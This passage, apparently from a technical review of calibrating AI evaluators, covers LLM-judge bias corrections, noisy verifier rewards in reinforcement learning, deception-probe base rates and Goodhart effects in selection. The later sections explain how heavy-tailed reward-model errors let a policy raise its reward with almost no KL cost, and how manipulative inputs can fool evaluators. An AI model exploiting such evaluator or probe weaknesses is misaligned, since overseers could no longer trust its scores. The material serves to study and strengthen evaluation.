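| Mathematics | 0.40 / 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Law | 0.14 / 0.18 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | 0.34 / 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.4 |

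In biology, the shared correction put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19, when Gemma was about 5 points ahead. The raw comparison already had the wrong sign, because the judge passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The shared correction more than doubled that error. Separate corrections gave an interval from −64 to +53, which is too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the sign right but overstated the lead, and its interval excluded the true value.

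In the law results, the raw lead was almost exactly correct even though both models' raw pass rates were far too high. Gemma's was 72%, while its true accuracy was 33%. Qwen's was inflated by a similar amount, and the two errors happened to cancel.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between them, before trusting a shared calibration. A large difference, as in biology, is a clear warning against sharing one, but a small difference is only weak evidence that sharing is safe. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a confident lead though the models were nearly tied.

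A judge can have the same J on two models and still need a different correction for each. Suppose its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8 on model A, but 0.9 and 0.7 on model B, so J is 0.6 for both. If both models are right 70% of the time, the shared correction puts A 17 points behind B. Developers therefore need to compare sensitivity and specificity separately, which requires labeling some outputs from every model and reduces the saving in labels.

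### Noisy verdicts as rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several answers to each question, a verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the pass-rate line applies here too. The average reward is the verifier's sensitivity for a correct answer and its false-positive rate for an incorrect one, so the expected difference is J instead of 1.

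GRPO, a common training method, takes a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the gap between correct and incorrect answers is then J/σ, where σ² = p(1 − p) and p is the observed pass rate. With a perfect verifier the gap would be 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). The ratio of the first gap to the second is the correlation between verdict and truth. The table gives this ratio for two verifiers with J = 0.6, so in every row 0.60 of the gap remains before the division.

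| True pass rate on the question | Sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7 | Sensitivity 0.6, specificity 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

Normalising restores part of the gap only when the observed pass rate is further from one half than the true rate. It helps most on hard questions with a verifier that rejects some correct answers but accepts no wrong ones. In other cases it shrinks the gap further.

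Rad and colleagues use this result to predict how training will go. If J is positive, the share of wrong answers falls toward zero. If J is zero, the share doesn't improve on average, and if J is negative, it grows until wrong answers dominate. They conclude that as long as J is positive, noise changes how fast the model learns but not the final result, and that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed.

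The paper's own formulas suggest a larger slowdown late in training. With a perfect verifier, the error rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of training steps, but if the verifier rejects some correct answers, it falls only as 1/t. The ratio of steps needed with the imperfect verifier to steps needed with a perfect one therefore keeps growing as the developer aims for a lower error rate.

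When Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python code with randomly flipped rewards, accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted. But the runs did not all reach the same accuracy within two passes through the data. Gupta and Joshi report final scores of 20.8 with clean rewards and, at J = 0.3, 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. The normalised gap also predicts that, at the same J, false positives lead to lower scores than false negatives on problems the model seldom solves.

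Other experiments in their review show that the outcome depends on the model. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped for 40% of questions (J = 0.2), compared with 76% on clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, even though a J of 0.4 should only slow learning.

### Correcting the rewards

Cai and colleagues tested two corrections. The backward correction applies the pass-rate formula to each verdict, replacing the reward r with (r − false-positive rate)/J. For the example judge, a pass becomes 1.17 and a fail becomes −0.5, so the average reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. If that rate is 0.2, a pass counts as +0.2 and a fail as −0.8, so the average reward is 0 for correct answers and −J for incorrect ones.

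Both corrections must come after group normalisation or replace it, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any linear change to the rewards. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values directly in the training update.

In one experiment, a rule-based checker assigned rewards, and a small LLM rechecked a sample of the answers it rejected to estimate the checker's false-negative rate. Across four models, the forward correction raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the uncorrected checker. Another experiment added artificial false negatives at a rate of 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. Training without correction lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%.

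These gains are hard to attribute to the removal of bias. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the average update, so when errors depend only on correctness, uncorrected rewards already give an average update in the right direction, with J times the size it would have under error-free rewards. Both corrections only rescale the verdict or shift it by a constant, so they cannot change that direction. The improvement must come from the size of the updates relative to the other parts of the training objective, from the change in normalisation, or from how passes and fails balance in small groups. An experiment that made the same changes without estimating error rates would help distinguish these explanations.

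### Errors that follow the model's own mistakes

All of these corrections use average error rates, and an average can hide questions on which the verifier rewards a wrong answer. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, and gives various other wrong answers the rest of the time. If the answer key contains that particular wrong answer, the verifier fails every correct answer and passes half of the incorrect ones, so J is −0.5 on this question. A wrong key that the model never produces would do much less harm, because every answer would fail and GRPO would have nothing to reinforce.

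If a fifth of the questions have the harmful kind of key and the verifier is perfect on the rest, the average sensitivity is 0.8 and the average false-positive rate is 0.1, assuming the questions are equally difficult. The overall J is then 0.7, well above zero. Dividing by 0.7 makes every update larger, including those that reinforce the model's own mistake.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with labels of this kind, which were taken from a model's own wrong answers. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of these labels rose, and with only these labels it dropped by 9.0 points on MATH-500. This probably understates the harm, since 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels were actually correct.

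Error rates also change as the model being trained improves. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, a verifier without access to reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest. If a developer measures J only once, before training, corrections based on that value will soon be inaccurate.

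## Finding the learned prior and comparing it with the real population

The slope of an evaluator's scores shows how strongly it shrinks them, but not toward which value. A judge with a shrinkage factor of 0.5 gives an answer worth 8 an average score of 6.5 if its learned prior centres on 5, and 8 if the prior centres on 8. A developer can work out the learned prior from the evaluator's behaviour and check whether that prior suits the answers being scored.

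### Why the three distributions differ

In the ideal limit, training on squared error makes the learned prior equal to the training prior. Real evaluators miss that limit for several reasons, one of which is regularization. Suppose the true values in training have mean 5 and standard deviation 2, and the noise also has standard deviation 2, so the best shrinkage factor is 0.5. If a ridge penalty halves that factor to 0.25, the scores match those of an evaluator whose prior has a standard deviation of 1.15 instead of 2. The prompt can also shift a language model's learned prior, as can the procedure that turns a network's output into a score.

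Scores at a single noise level show the width of the learned prior only relative to the noise the evaluator assumes. A factor of 0.25 could also come from an evaluator that assumes the right spread of true values but overestimates the noise as 3.5. The two evaluators agree on the score of every item, so the difference between them matters only if the noise changes.

The target distribution can change while the evaluator stays the same. A model's answers improve during reinforcement learning, so a reward model trained on its early answers soon scores better ones. A deception probe trained on equal numbers of honest and deceptive replies may be used on replies that are almost all honest.

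### Where the score line crosses the truth

In the Gaussian case, items with true value T score m + k(T − m) on average, where m is the centre of the learned prior. The average score equals the true value when T = m. A developer who has fitted a line to scores against true values, with slope k and intercept a, can calculate m as a/(1 − k).

If a judge is also severe or lenient, adding a constant c to every score, the crossing is at m + c/(1 − k), so even a small constant moves it far when there is little shrinkage. With c = −0.2, the crossing moves down by 0.4 points when k is 0.5 and by 2 points when k is 0.9. A crossing below the bottom of the scale, like the one that Rao and Callison-Burch's essay grades imply for Jev, is a sign that severity outweighs shrinkage.

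Noise in the human ratings also moves the point where the fitted line crosses the line where score equals rating. Suppose an evaluator with prior mean m = 5 and slope k = 0.5 scores a population whose true values average 8, so its scores average 6.5. If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.5, the uncorrected slope is 0.25 and the crossing is at 6 instead of 5. Even for a judge that makes no errors, the uncorrected line crosses at the population average, which looks like a learned prior but is only regression to the mean. The slope therefore needs the two-rater correction before anyone looks for the crossing.

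### Where scores converge as the noise rises

A good estimator relies more on its prior as the signal gets worse. For m = 5 and t = 2, an item worth 9 scores 7 on average when s = 2, 5.8 when s = 4 and 5.2 when s = 8. An item worth 1 scores 3, 4.2 and 4.8. The scores converge on 5, and you can see this without knowing the items' true values.

Adding heavy noise can distinguish evaluators that have the same crossing point. Suppose one evaluator has m = 5, k = 0.5 and no severity constant, and a second has m = 8, k = 0.5 and a severity constant of −1.5. Both score 2.5 + 0.5S, so they give every item the same score. But if both adjust correctly to noise and the constant stays fixed, heavy noise moves the first evaluator's scores toward 5 and the second's toward 6.5.

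The method only works on an evaluator that gives its input less weight as the noise increases. A linear probe keeps the same weight however noisy its input is, so its scores spread out instead of converging. The added noise must also not change the true value. Blurring a picture of a line doesn't change the line's length, but cutting an essay in half may lower the grade it deserves. For LLM judges, withholding an answer key is cleaner. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, judges' ratings moved toward the middle of the scale when they had no answer key. Very heavy noise can also make the input so unlike the training data that the evaluator's response shows little about how it ordinarily scores.

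### The reverse slope on the target population

The remaining method compares the learned prior with the target distribution directly. A developer draws random items from the target population, has people rate them, and regresses the ratings on the evaluator's scores. In the Gaussian case the slope is

k·t² / (k²·(t² + s²)) = [t² / (t² + s²)] / k,

where t and s now describe the target population and k is the factor the evaluator uses. The result is the factor that would suit the population divided by the factor in use.

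One rating per item is enough because the ratings are now the output of the regression. Errors in them add scatter but don't flatten the line, provided they average zero and are unrelated to the evaluator's own errors. The items have to be a random sample. Choosing extra items from the ends of the scale helps when measuring the forward slope, but here it would make the sample's distribution wider than the target distribution.

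The table shows how the evaluator trained on values with mean 5 and standard deviation 2 performs on two other populations. The noise has standard deviation 2 throughout.

| Target population (mean, standard deviation) | Average score | Forward slope | Reverse slope | Mean squared error | Lowest possible error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5, 2 (as in training) | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
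| 8, 1 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| 5, 4 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 5 | 3.2 |

For the population with mean 8 and standard deviation 1, the scores average 1.5 points too low, and a one-point difference in score corresponds to a true difference of 0.4 points on average. The evaluator is less accurate than a constant guess of 8, which has a mean squared error of 1. For the population with standard deviation 4, a one-point difference in score corresponds to a true difference of 1.6 points on average. The raw signal, with a mean squared error of 4, is more accurate than the shrunken score for this population.

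A reverse slope below 1 means that the scores vary more than the evaluator's information justifies. The usual reading is that the learned prior is too wide for the population, but overfitting has the same effect, as does noise that the evaluator ignores. For example, the linear probe on messier text also had a reverse slope of 0.4. We can distinguish the two cases by the standard deviation of the scores, which was 2.2 for that probe and is 1.1 in the narrow population here.

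A value above 1 means the evaluator shrinks too much for the population, because its learned prior is too narrow, its signal has become cleaner than it was in training, or a penalty has flattened its scores. A slope of 1 with a gap between the average score and the average rating suggests a prior centred in the wrong place, or severity. None of these results rules out shrinkage, since the forward slope is 0.5 in every row.

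Two hundred ratings with an error variance of 1 would be enough to estimate the slope of 0.4 to within about 0.17 and so distinguish it from 1. But raters who avoid the ends of the scale lower the reverse slope. If their ratings keep only 80% of each true difference, even a well-matched evaluator has a reverse slope of 0.8.

### A two-way test with a known prior

Raj and Esha (2026), in *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors*, measured both slopes in a setting where they knew the true prior. A calorimeter measures the energy of particles from a collision, using a grid of cells called towers, some of which may be dead. Their methods fill in the missing energies with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. The model had learned what a full image of 24 by 64 towers looks like by training on simulated gold–gold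 collisions.

Raj and Esha generated 1,000 images with this model, hid the same 8-by-8 block of towers in each, and had four algorithms fill the block 50 times per image. The true value was the block's average energy, and the estimate was the average over the 50 fills. Because the hidden values came from the same model that served as the prior, any miscalibration beyond chance had to come from the algorithm. A simple baseline filled the block with the average of the working towers.

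The crossing points in the table are calculated from the study's fitted lines and are uncertain by several hundredths. The slopes have standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03.

| Method | Average estimate (truth: 0.712) | Forward slope | Crossing point | Reverse slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of working towers | 0.648 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| GGD | 0.708 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| DDRM | 0.739 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
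| RePaint | 0.713 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| DDNM | 0.711 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 1.02 |

DDNM has the lowest forward slope and the best calibration. An audit based only on the forward slope would have ranked GGD first and DDNM last.

The product of the two slopes is the squared correlation between estimate and truth, and it lies between 0.61 and 0.63 for all five methods. So the crude baseline tracked differences in the block's average energy about as well as the diffusion methods did. The methods differ on this test in how far they spread their estimates and where they centred them. With a squared correlation of about 0.62, a calibrated estimator must also have a forward slope of about 0.62.

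The baseline's reverse slope of 0.82 shows that it shrinks too little. It uses the average of the other towers without shrinking it, as if the true block averages varied more than they do. In the Gaussian formula, a forward slope of 0.75 instead of the correct 0.62 corresponds to assuming a prior variance about twice as large as it should be for that level of noise. The assumed prior is also centred too low. The hidden block was brighter on average than the rest of the detector, so the baseline's estimates were about 9% low.

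GGD is more instructive for evaluators built on neural networks, because it used the same network and training prior as the other three algorithms, yet the learned priors differed. At each step, GGD adjusts the image to agree more closely with the working towers, and the result behaves as if the prior variance were about three times too large.

DDRM's reverse slope is close to 1, but its estimates are too high on average and its crossing point is off by about 0.08. In a further check, its 50 fills varied too little, so it was also overconfident. Raj and Esha got better-calibrated results by lowering the setting that controls how much fresh randomness DDRM adds.

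Averaging many fills matters for these results. A perfect sampler would have a reverse slope of about 0.99 with 50 fills per image but only 0.62 with one, because a single fill contains as much random variation as the truth. An LLM judge that samples one grade from its distribution has the same problem.

The study also enlarged the hidden block from 6 by 6 towers to 12 by 12, and DDNM's forward slope rose from 0.51 to 0.74. A larger block removes more information, but it also changes the estimated quantity to an average over more towers, in which individual errors partly cancel. Enlarging the block is therefore not a way to find the prior by raising the noise, because that method requires the estimated quantity to stay the same.

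### Calibrations that carry their training distribution with them

With a real detector, the prior in the training simulation may differ from the distribution in nature. Gambhir and colleagues isolated the prior's effect first in a Gaussian example and then with particle jets. In one Gaussian run, the noise had twice the standard deviation of the true values, so k was 0.2. The average estimate for an item one unit above the mean was therefore only 0.2 units above it, even though the training and test data came from the same distribution.

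The jet calibration that failed on the narrow peak of masses shows the effect in isolation, because the two samples differed only in their distribution of true masses. Both came from the same simulated collisions, so the detector's response to a given mass was the same. Reweighting the events gave the true masses in the peak a bell curve around 2.8 TeV with a standard deviation of 10 GeV. A maximum-likelihood calibration worked on both samples.

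The paper points out that the reverse transfer also fails. A network trained on the narrow peak learns that nearly every event has a mass of 2.8 TeV. If the detector noise were 100 GeV, k would be 0.01, and the network would map almost any reading to the peak.

There may also be no crossing point to find if the distribution falls steeply. If the prior density falls exponentially, as e^(−λT), and the noise is normal with standard deviation s, the best estimate is S − λs². The forward slope is then 1, and every score is too low by the same amount. For example, if answers become half as common with each extra point of quality and s = 1, the evaluator scores everything 0.69 points too low. At a single noise level, this offset looks exactly like severity, but doubling s quadruples the offset, while a fixed severity would stay the same.

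Gambhir and colleagues found a related problem in a correction that never uses true values. It stretches simulated detector readings until their distribution matches that of the real readings. For Gaussian data with a training mean of 0, the correction multiplies each reading x by a constant α. For data with mean μ, the right correction would be αx + μ(1 − α), so multiplying by α alone gives an error of (α − 1)μ. With α = 1.2 and μ = 3, every corrected reading is 0.6 too high. In the jet example, the correction matched the two distributions on the original sample but overshot on the narrow peak. A developer who rescales a judge's scores to match the distribution of human grades on one dataset would risk the same error when applying that rescaling to another.

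### Magnitude estimates by language models

Psychologists have long studied shrinkage by asking people to judge lengths, distances and durations. People's answers lean toward the middle of the range they have recently seen. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, gave nine language models four tasks of this kind:

- Estimate the position of a marker on a line, from 0 to 1.
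- Estimate the ratio of a shorter line to a longer one.
- Estimate the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path.
- Estimate how long a conversation lasted from its transcript.

The models received the line and path tasks as text, as an image or as both. Each task had three sessions with different but overlapping ranges of true values. The team told the models to answer with a number and no reasoning, but could not fully enforce this for GPT-5 Mini.

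To each set of answers, Ma and colleagues fitted the formula

answer = (1 − w) × true value + w × prior mean,

with random error added. The prior weight w equals 1 − k, and the fitted prior mean is the crossing point. Llama-4 Maverick's estimates of line ratios fitted this pattern well, leaning toward the middle of each session's range much as people's answers do.

A good fit to this formula is weak evidence of Bayesian reasoning, because any straight line with a slope between 0 and 1 has the same form. A model that always hedged toward 0.5 would fit perfectly. The team therefore tested five changes to the conditions, checking each time whether w rose when a Bayesian observer's would. They blurred the images by a constant amount, blurred them more and more over the session, warned the model that its data were noisy, told it the range of earlier values, or showed it a longer history of trials.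 Each change scored +1 if w did not fall and −1 if it did, but 0 if w exceeded 0.9, since the model was then giving almost no weight to the observation.

The table adds up the published scores for the three tasks with images. The maximum is 15.

| Model | Line ratio | Marker | Path | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Mini | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 11.9 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 3.2 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 10.9 |
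| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| Phi 4 Multimodal | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 32B | −2.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.9 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.7 | −1.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If the 15 changes in w were coin flips, the total would have a standard deviation of almost 4. Only GPT-5 Mini and Llama-4 Maverick have scores clearly beyond what chance would produce. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably adapt on the marker task, and the results for the last four models in the table could easily be luck. The score also counts only the direction of each change, so a model could get the maximum score while shrinking far too much or too little.

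These experiments mostly reveal a prior that the model picked up during the session. Each prompt included earlier stimuli and the model's own answers to them, and Ma and colleagues describe this history as the basis of the Bayesian behaviour. When they gave the models a wrong range for earlier values, errors generally grew. To find the prior that a judge brings from training, a developer would have to make it score each item in a fresh prompt with no examples or history.

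### A prior that comes from the prompt

An earlier score in the prompt can have the same influence on a judge. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tested eight models as judges of 20 fixed answers, such as summaries and code reviews, scored from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the answer and the rubric. In another, it also described the answer as a revision and gave an attempt number and a made-up earlier score, drawn at random between 0 and 3.99.

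Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in the second condition. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B, while Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear change. With a pass mark of 4, the share of answers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed fell by 22 percentage points. The models' weights and the answers were the same in both conditions, so training cannot explain the difference.

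If a judge treats the earlier score as the centre of its prior and gives that prior weight w, its score should rise by w for each extra point in the earlier score. On average, it should shift by w times the distance from its usual score to the earlier one. For one summary, GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.27 per point, which predicts an average drop of 0.47 from its usual 4.25. The actual drop was 0.43, close to the predicted value.

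Other results don't fit. GPT-4.1's average score for a creative-writing answer dropped from 5.0 to about 4.4, and the value of the earlier score barely affected the probability of each leading digit. When the prompt for the summary told the judge to disregard earlier scores, their value no longer affected the new score, but it still dropped by 0.46 on average. In those cases the judge may have lowered its score because it was told that the answer was a revision and had failed before. The experiment can't separate that from the effect of the earlier score, because the two conditions also differed in attempt number and prompt layout.

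Moving toward an earlier score can be reasonable, because a real score from a competent judge is evidence about quality, and the models had no information showing that these scores were random. The problem arises when a developer counts two judgments as independent even though the second is partly based on the first. In a separate test on business messages with human labels, GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of another classifier's mistakes when the prompt included no earlier label, and 11% when it included the wrong label.

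### Base rates and probes

For a probe that outputs a probability, the prior is the share of positive examples in its training data. Suppose a developer trains a deception probe on equal numbers of honest and deceptive replies, and 95% of the replies it scores at 0.95 are deceptive. Those are odds of 19 to 1. Since the training odds were even, a deceptive reply must be 19 times as likely as an honest one to produce activations with that score.

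Now suppose that only 1% of replies in use are deceptive, which makes the starting odds 1 to 99. Multiplying by 19 gives 19 to 99, or a probability of 0.16. The general rule is

new odds = probe's odds × (target base-rate odds / training base-rate odds).

| Probe output, learned at 50% positives | Probability when 1% are positive |
| --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.91 |

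Particle physicists mostly avoid this problem because, as Gambhir and colleagues note, they seldom read a classifier's output as a probability.

On the log-odds scale, this mismatch makes every output too high by the same amount, 4.6. A developer can check for it by fitting a logistic regression of human labels on the probe's log odds, using random replies from the target population. A slope of 1 and an intercept of −4.6 suggest that only the base rate has changed. The check requires many human labels, because at 1% positives a random sample of 10,000 replies contains only about 100 deceptive ones.

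The rule also assumes that honest replies produce the same activations in use as in training, and that deceptive replies do too. If users ask for fiction or role-play that was missing from the training data, the activations for honest replies may look more like those for deceptive replies, and adjusting the base rate will not fix that.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. They set the decision threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies unrelated to deception, rather than reading its output as a probability. At that threshold, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests, which included a model concealing insider trading.

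When a developer sets a probe's threshold on control data, the share of deceptive examples in training ideally doesn't affect which replies the probe flags. Changing that share would add the same constant to every reply's log odds and to the threshold. The developer also doesn't need to estimate how common deception is in use. But the false-positive rate carries over only if honest replies in use resemble the control chats.

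The share of flags that are correct still depends on the base rate of deception. If the probe catches 95% of deceptive replies and flags 1% of honest ones, about half of its flags are correct when 1% of replies are deceptive, but fewer than one in ten are correct when 0.1% are deceptive.

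## What shrinkage does when scores are used to select or to train

Developers use scores to pick the best of several answers, to filter training data and to decide which behaviour training reinforces. Each use favours items that happened to be scored too high, and the main argument for shrinkage is that it corrects for this.

### The optimizer's curse

The option with the highest noisy estimate usually turns out worse than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased given the truth. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that selection alone causes this disappointment. Their simplest example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth exactly 0 and estimates with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of which is error. With 30 such options, it would average about 2. The disappointment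 is smaller when the true values are further apart, and Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of some of their simulated figures doesn't change this finding.

In the running example, the prior mean is 5, and the true values and the noise each have a standard deviation of 2. The highest signal among ten answers averages 9.35, but the true value of the answer with that signal averages 7.18. With a hundred answers, these averages are 12.1 and 8.5.

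The posterior mean removes the overstatement if the prior is right. Given the signals, each answer's expected true value equals its score. This holds even for the highest-scoring answer, because the selection depends only on the signals. The best of ten therefore scores 7.18 on average, which matches its average true value. Shrinking all the scores equally keeps their order the same, so it doesn't change which answer is selected. But it helps a developer decide whether that answer is good enough or whether more samples are worth drawing. Going from ten answers to a hundred appears to gain 2.7 points on the raw signals but actually gains 1.4.

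If the prior is wrong, the selected answer's score can again overstate its quality. When the same evaluator scores a population with a standard deviation of 1, its reverse slope is 0.4. The highest-scoring of ten answers then scores 1.7 points above average but is only 0.7 points better than the average answer. Mudd and four co-authors (2025) address this problem for companies that run many online experiments and use the same data to choose a winner and estimate its effect. Their method gives each experiment its own shrinkage factor, which makes the estimates less sensitive to the choice of prior.

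### Unequal noise changes the ranking

Suppose that true values have mean 5 and variance 4, and that a judge sees answer A more noisily than answer B.

| Answer | Signal | Noise variance | Shrinkage factor | Score | Score if A's class averages 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 12 | 0.25 | 6 | 8.25 |
| B | 8 | 4/3 | 0.75 | 7.25 | 7.25 |

A has the higher signal, but B has the higher score and a 73% chance of being the better answer. Choosing by the raw signal would lose 1.25 points on average.

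That conclusion depends on the prior. If A belongs to a class of answers with a true average of 8 and the same variance, its score should be 8.25, and choosing B loses 1 point on average. A becomes the better choice once the average of its class passes 6.67. Errors in the prior matter most for the noisiest items, because each point of error in the prior mean moves A's score by 0.75 and B's by only 0.25.

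Unequal noise also affects which kinds of item a filter keeps. Suppose a developer uses the judge from the first section, which scores mathematical answers fairly accurately (s = 1) and essays poorly (s = 4), to select the top tenth of a pool with equal numbers of each. The two kinds are equally good, so half of the truly best items are essays.

| Developer selects by | Essays among the items kept | Average true value of the items kept |
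| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw signal | 86% | 6.7 |
| Posterior mean | 14% | 7.6 |

Selecting by posterior mean yields better items on average. But a training set made up of those items would contain few essays, so a developer who wants both kinds of item would do better to select within each kind.

### How the tails of the error matter

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In regressional Goodhart, this happens because selecting for a noisy measure also selects for its noise. The damage is limited in the Gaussian case because each extra point on the measure still raises the expected true value by a fixed fraction k of a point. Stronger selection therefore keeps finding better items on average.

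Other error distributions can give very different results. Suppose true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and an item's signal is 12 points above average. If the errors are also normal with a standard deviation of 2, the item is about 8,000 times as likely to be 6 points above average with an error of 6 as to be average with an error of 12. If the density of large errors instead falls as 1/x⁴, the item is more than five times as likely to be average with an error of 12 as to be 6 points above average with an error of 6.

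Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove results for errors that are independent of the true value. If the error has a lighter tail than any exponential and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the selected items grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true values have a sufficiently lighter tail, that average eventually returns to the population average. The paper calls this outcome "catastrophic" because selection ends up giving no improvement, even though it does no harm.

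Independence is hard to defend for a real evaluator. A careful expert may rate ordinary research proposals accurately, yet give a high rating to a worthless proposal written to manipulate experts. The error then depends on the kind of proposal, and strong selection on the expert's ratings will pick more of the manipulative ones. The expert's record on ordinary proposals would not show how large the errors on manipulative ones are.

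Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice, and they show that a natural weaker assumption, that errors average zero at every true value, isn't enough. In their counterexample, true values are standard normal, and errors have variance 4 for true values between −1 and 1 and are zero outside that range. A score of 10 then almost certainly belongs to a mediocre item with a large error, because a true value of 10 is far rarer. The paper gives 0 as the limiting true value under ever stronger selection, but the limit should be 1, because items worth nearly 1 need the smallest error to reach a given score. Either way, stronger selection eventually stops improving the true value of the selected items, whereas it would keep doing so if errors had variance 4 everywhere. Selection fails here because excellent items are scored with perfect accuracy, so nearly all extreme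 scores come from mediocre ones.

### Heavy tails under a KL penalty

When developers train a language model against a reward model, they usually penalise it for drifting from the original model. The standard objective is

average reward − β × KL divergence,

where the KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for its responses have moved, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The hope is that a model that stays close to the original will also stay where the reward model is accurate.

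Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail if the reward has a heavy tail among the original model's responses. Suppose the probability of a reward above x is 1/x³. Raising the probability of responses with rewards above 10 from one in a thousand to one in ten adds at least 1 to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of 0.37. Raising the probability of responses with rewards above 1,000 to one in a thousand adds about as much to the average reward, but the KL divergence is only 0.013. With higher thresholds, the same gain is possible with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If those extreme rewards are errors, the trained model gives almost the same responses as before, with almost the same true quality, while its average reward can be arbitrarily high.

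When errors are light-tailed and independent and true values have no upper limit, the penalty works as intended, and the true value of the best policy grows without limit as β falls. Heavy-tailed errors don't guarantee failure, because the policies that exploit them are only one kind of high-reward policy, and training may not find them.

Rewards from two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal, although its scores for random text were harder to classify. Kwa and colleagues also searched for text with extreme rewards. The highest reward they found was 2.24, compared with a base average of 0.33. Producing that text 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This is good evidence against an easily found heavy tail in that model, but the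 search can't rule out a heavy tail, and light-tailed rewards don't show whether the errors are independent of quality.

### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection samples n answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so severity and equal shrinkage have no effect on the result. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express the average true value of the selected answer as

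V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1.

Q(u) is the average true value of answers at score quantile u, so Q(0.99) is the average for answers that outscore 99% of the other answers to the same prompt. A larger n puts more weight on the top of this curve. At n = 64, about half the weight is on the top 1% of scores.

Gui and colleagues prove that V can fall as n grows only if Q falls somewhere. If the scores are calibrated for each prompt, a higher score means a higher average true value, so Q never falls and extra samples never hurt on average. Calibrated scores must rank some extreme signals below more moderate ones when the error distribution gives the extreme signals a lower average true value, and multiplying all the scores by a constant can't do this.

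When true values are bounded and errors are independent, the tail of the error distribution determines how the quality of the selected answer changes as the number of samples, n, grows. With normal errors, the selected answer approaches the best possible value. With Laplace errors, whose density falls exponentially, quality levels off. For example, if half of all answers are correct, correct answers score 1 point higher on average and the Laplace scale is 1, accuracy never exceeds 73%, however large n is. With heavier tails, such as those of Student's t distribution, quality peaks and then falls back to that of a random answer. In one case with half the answers correct, the best n was 11 for a t distribution with three degrees of freedom and between 22 and 24 for one with five.

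A higher correlation between score and truth delays this decline but doesn't prevent it. In simulations with a very heavy-tailed error, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32.

Selecting answers by score can do worse than choosing at random when the noise in the scores varies with the true value. Suppose half of the answers are good, with a true value of 7 and a noise standard deviation of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 3 and a noise standard deviation of 3.

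| Signal | Share of good answers | Average true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
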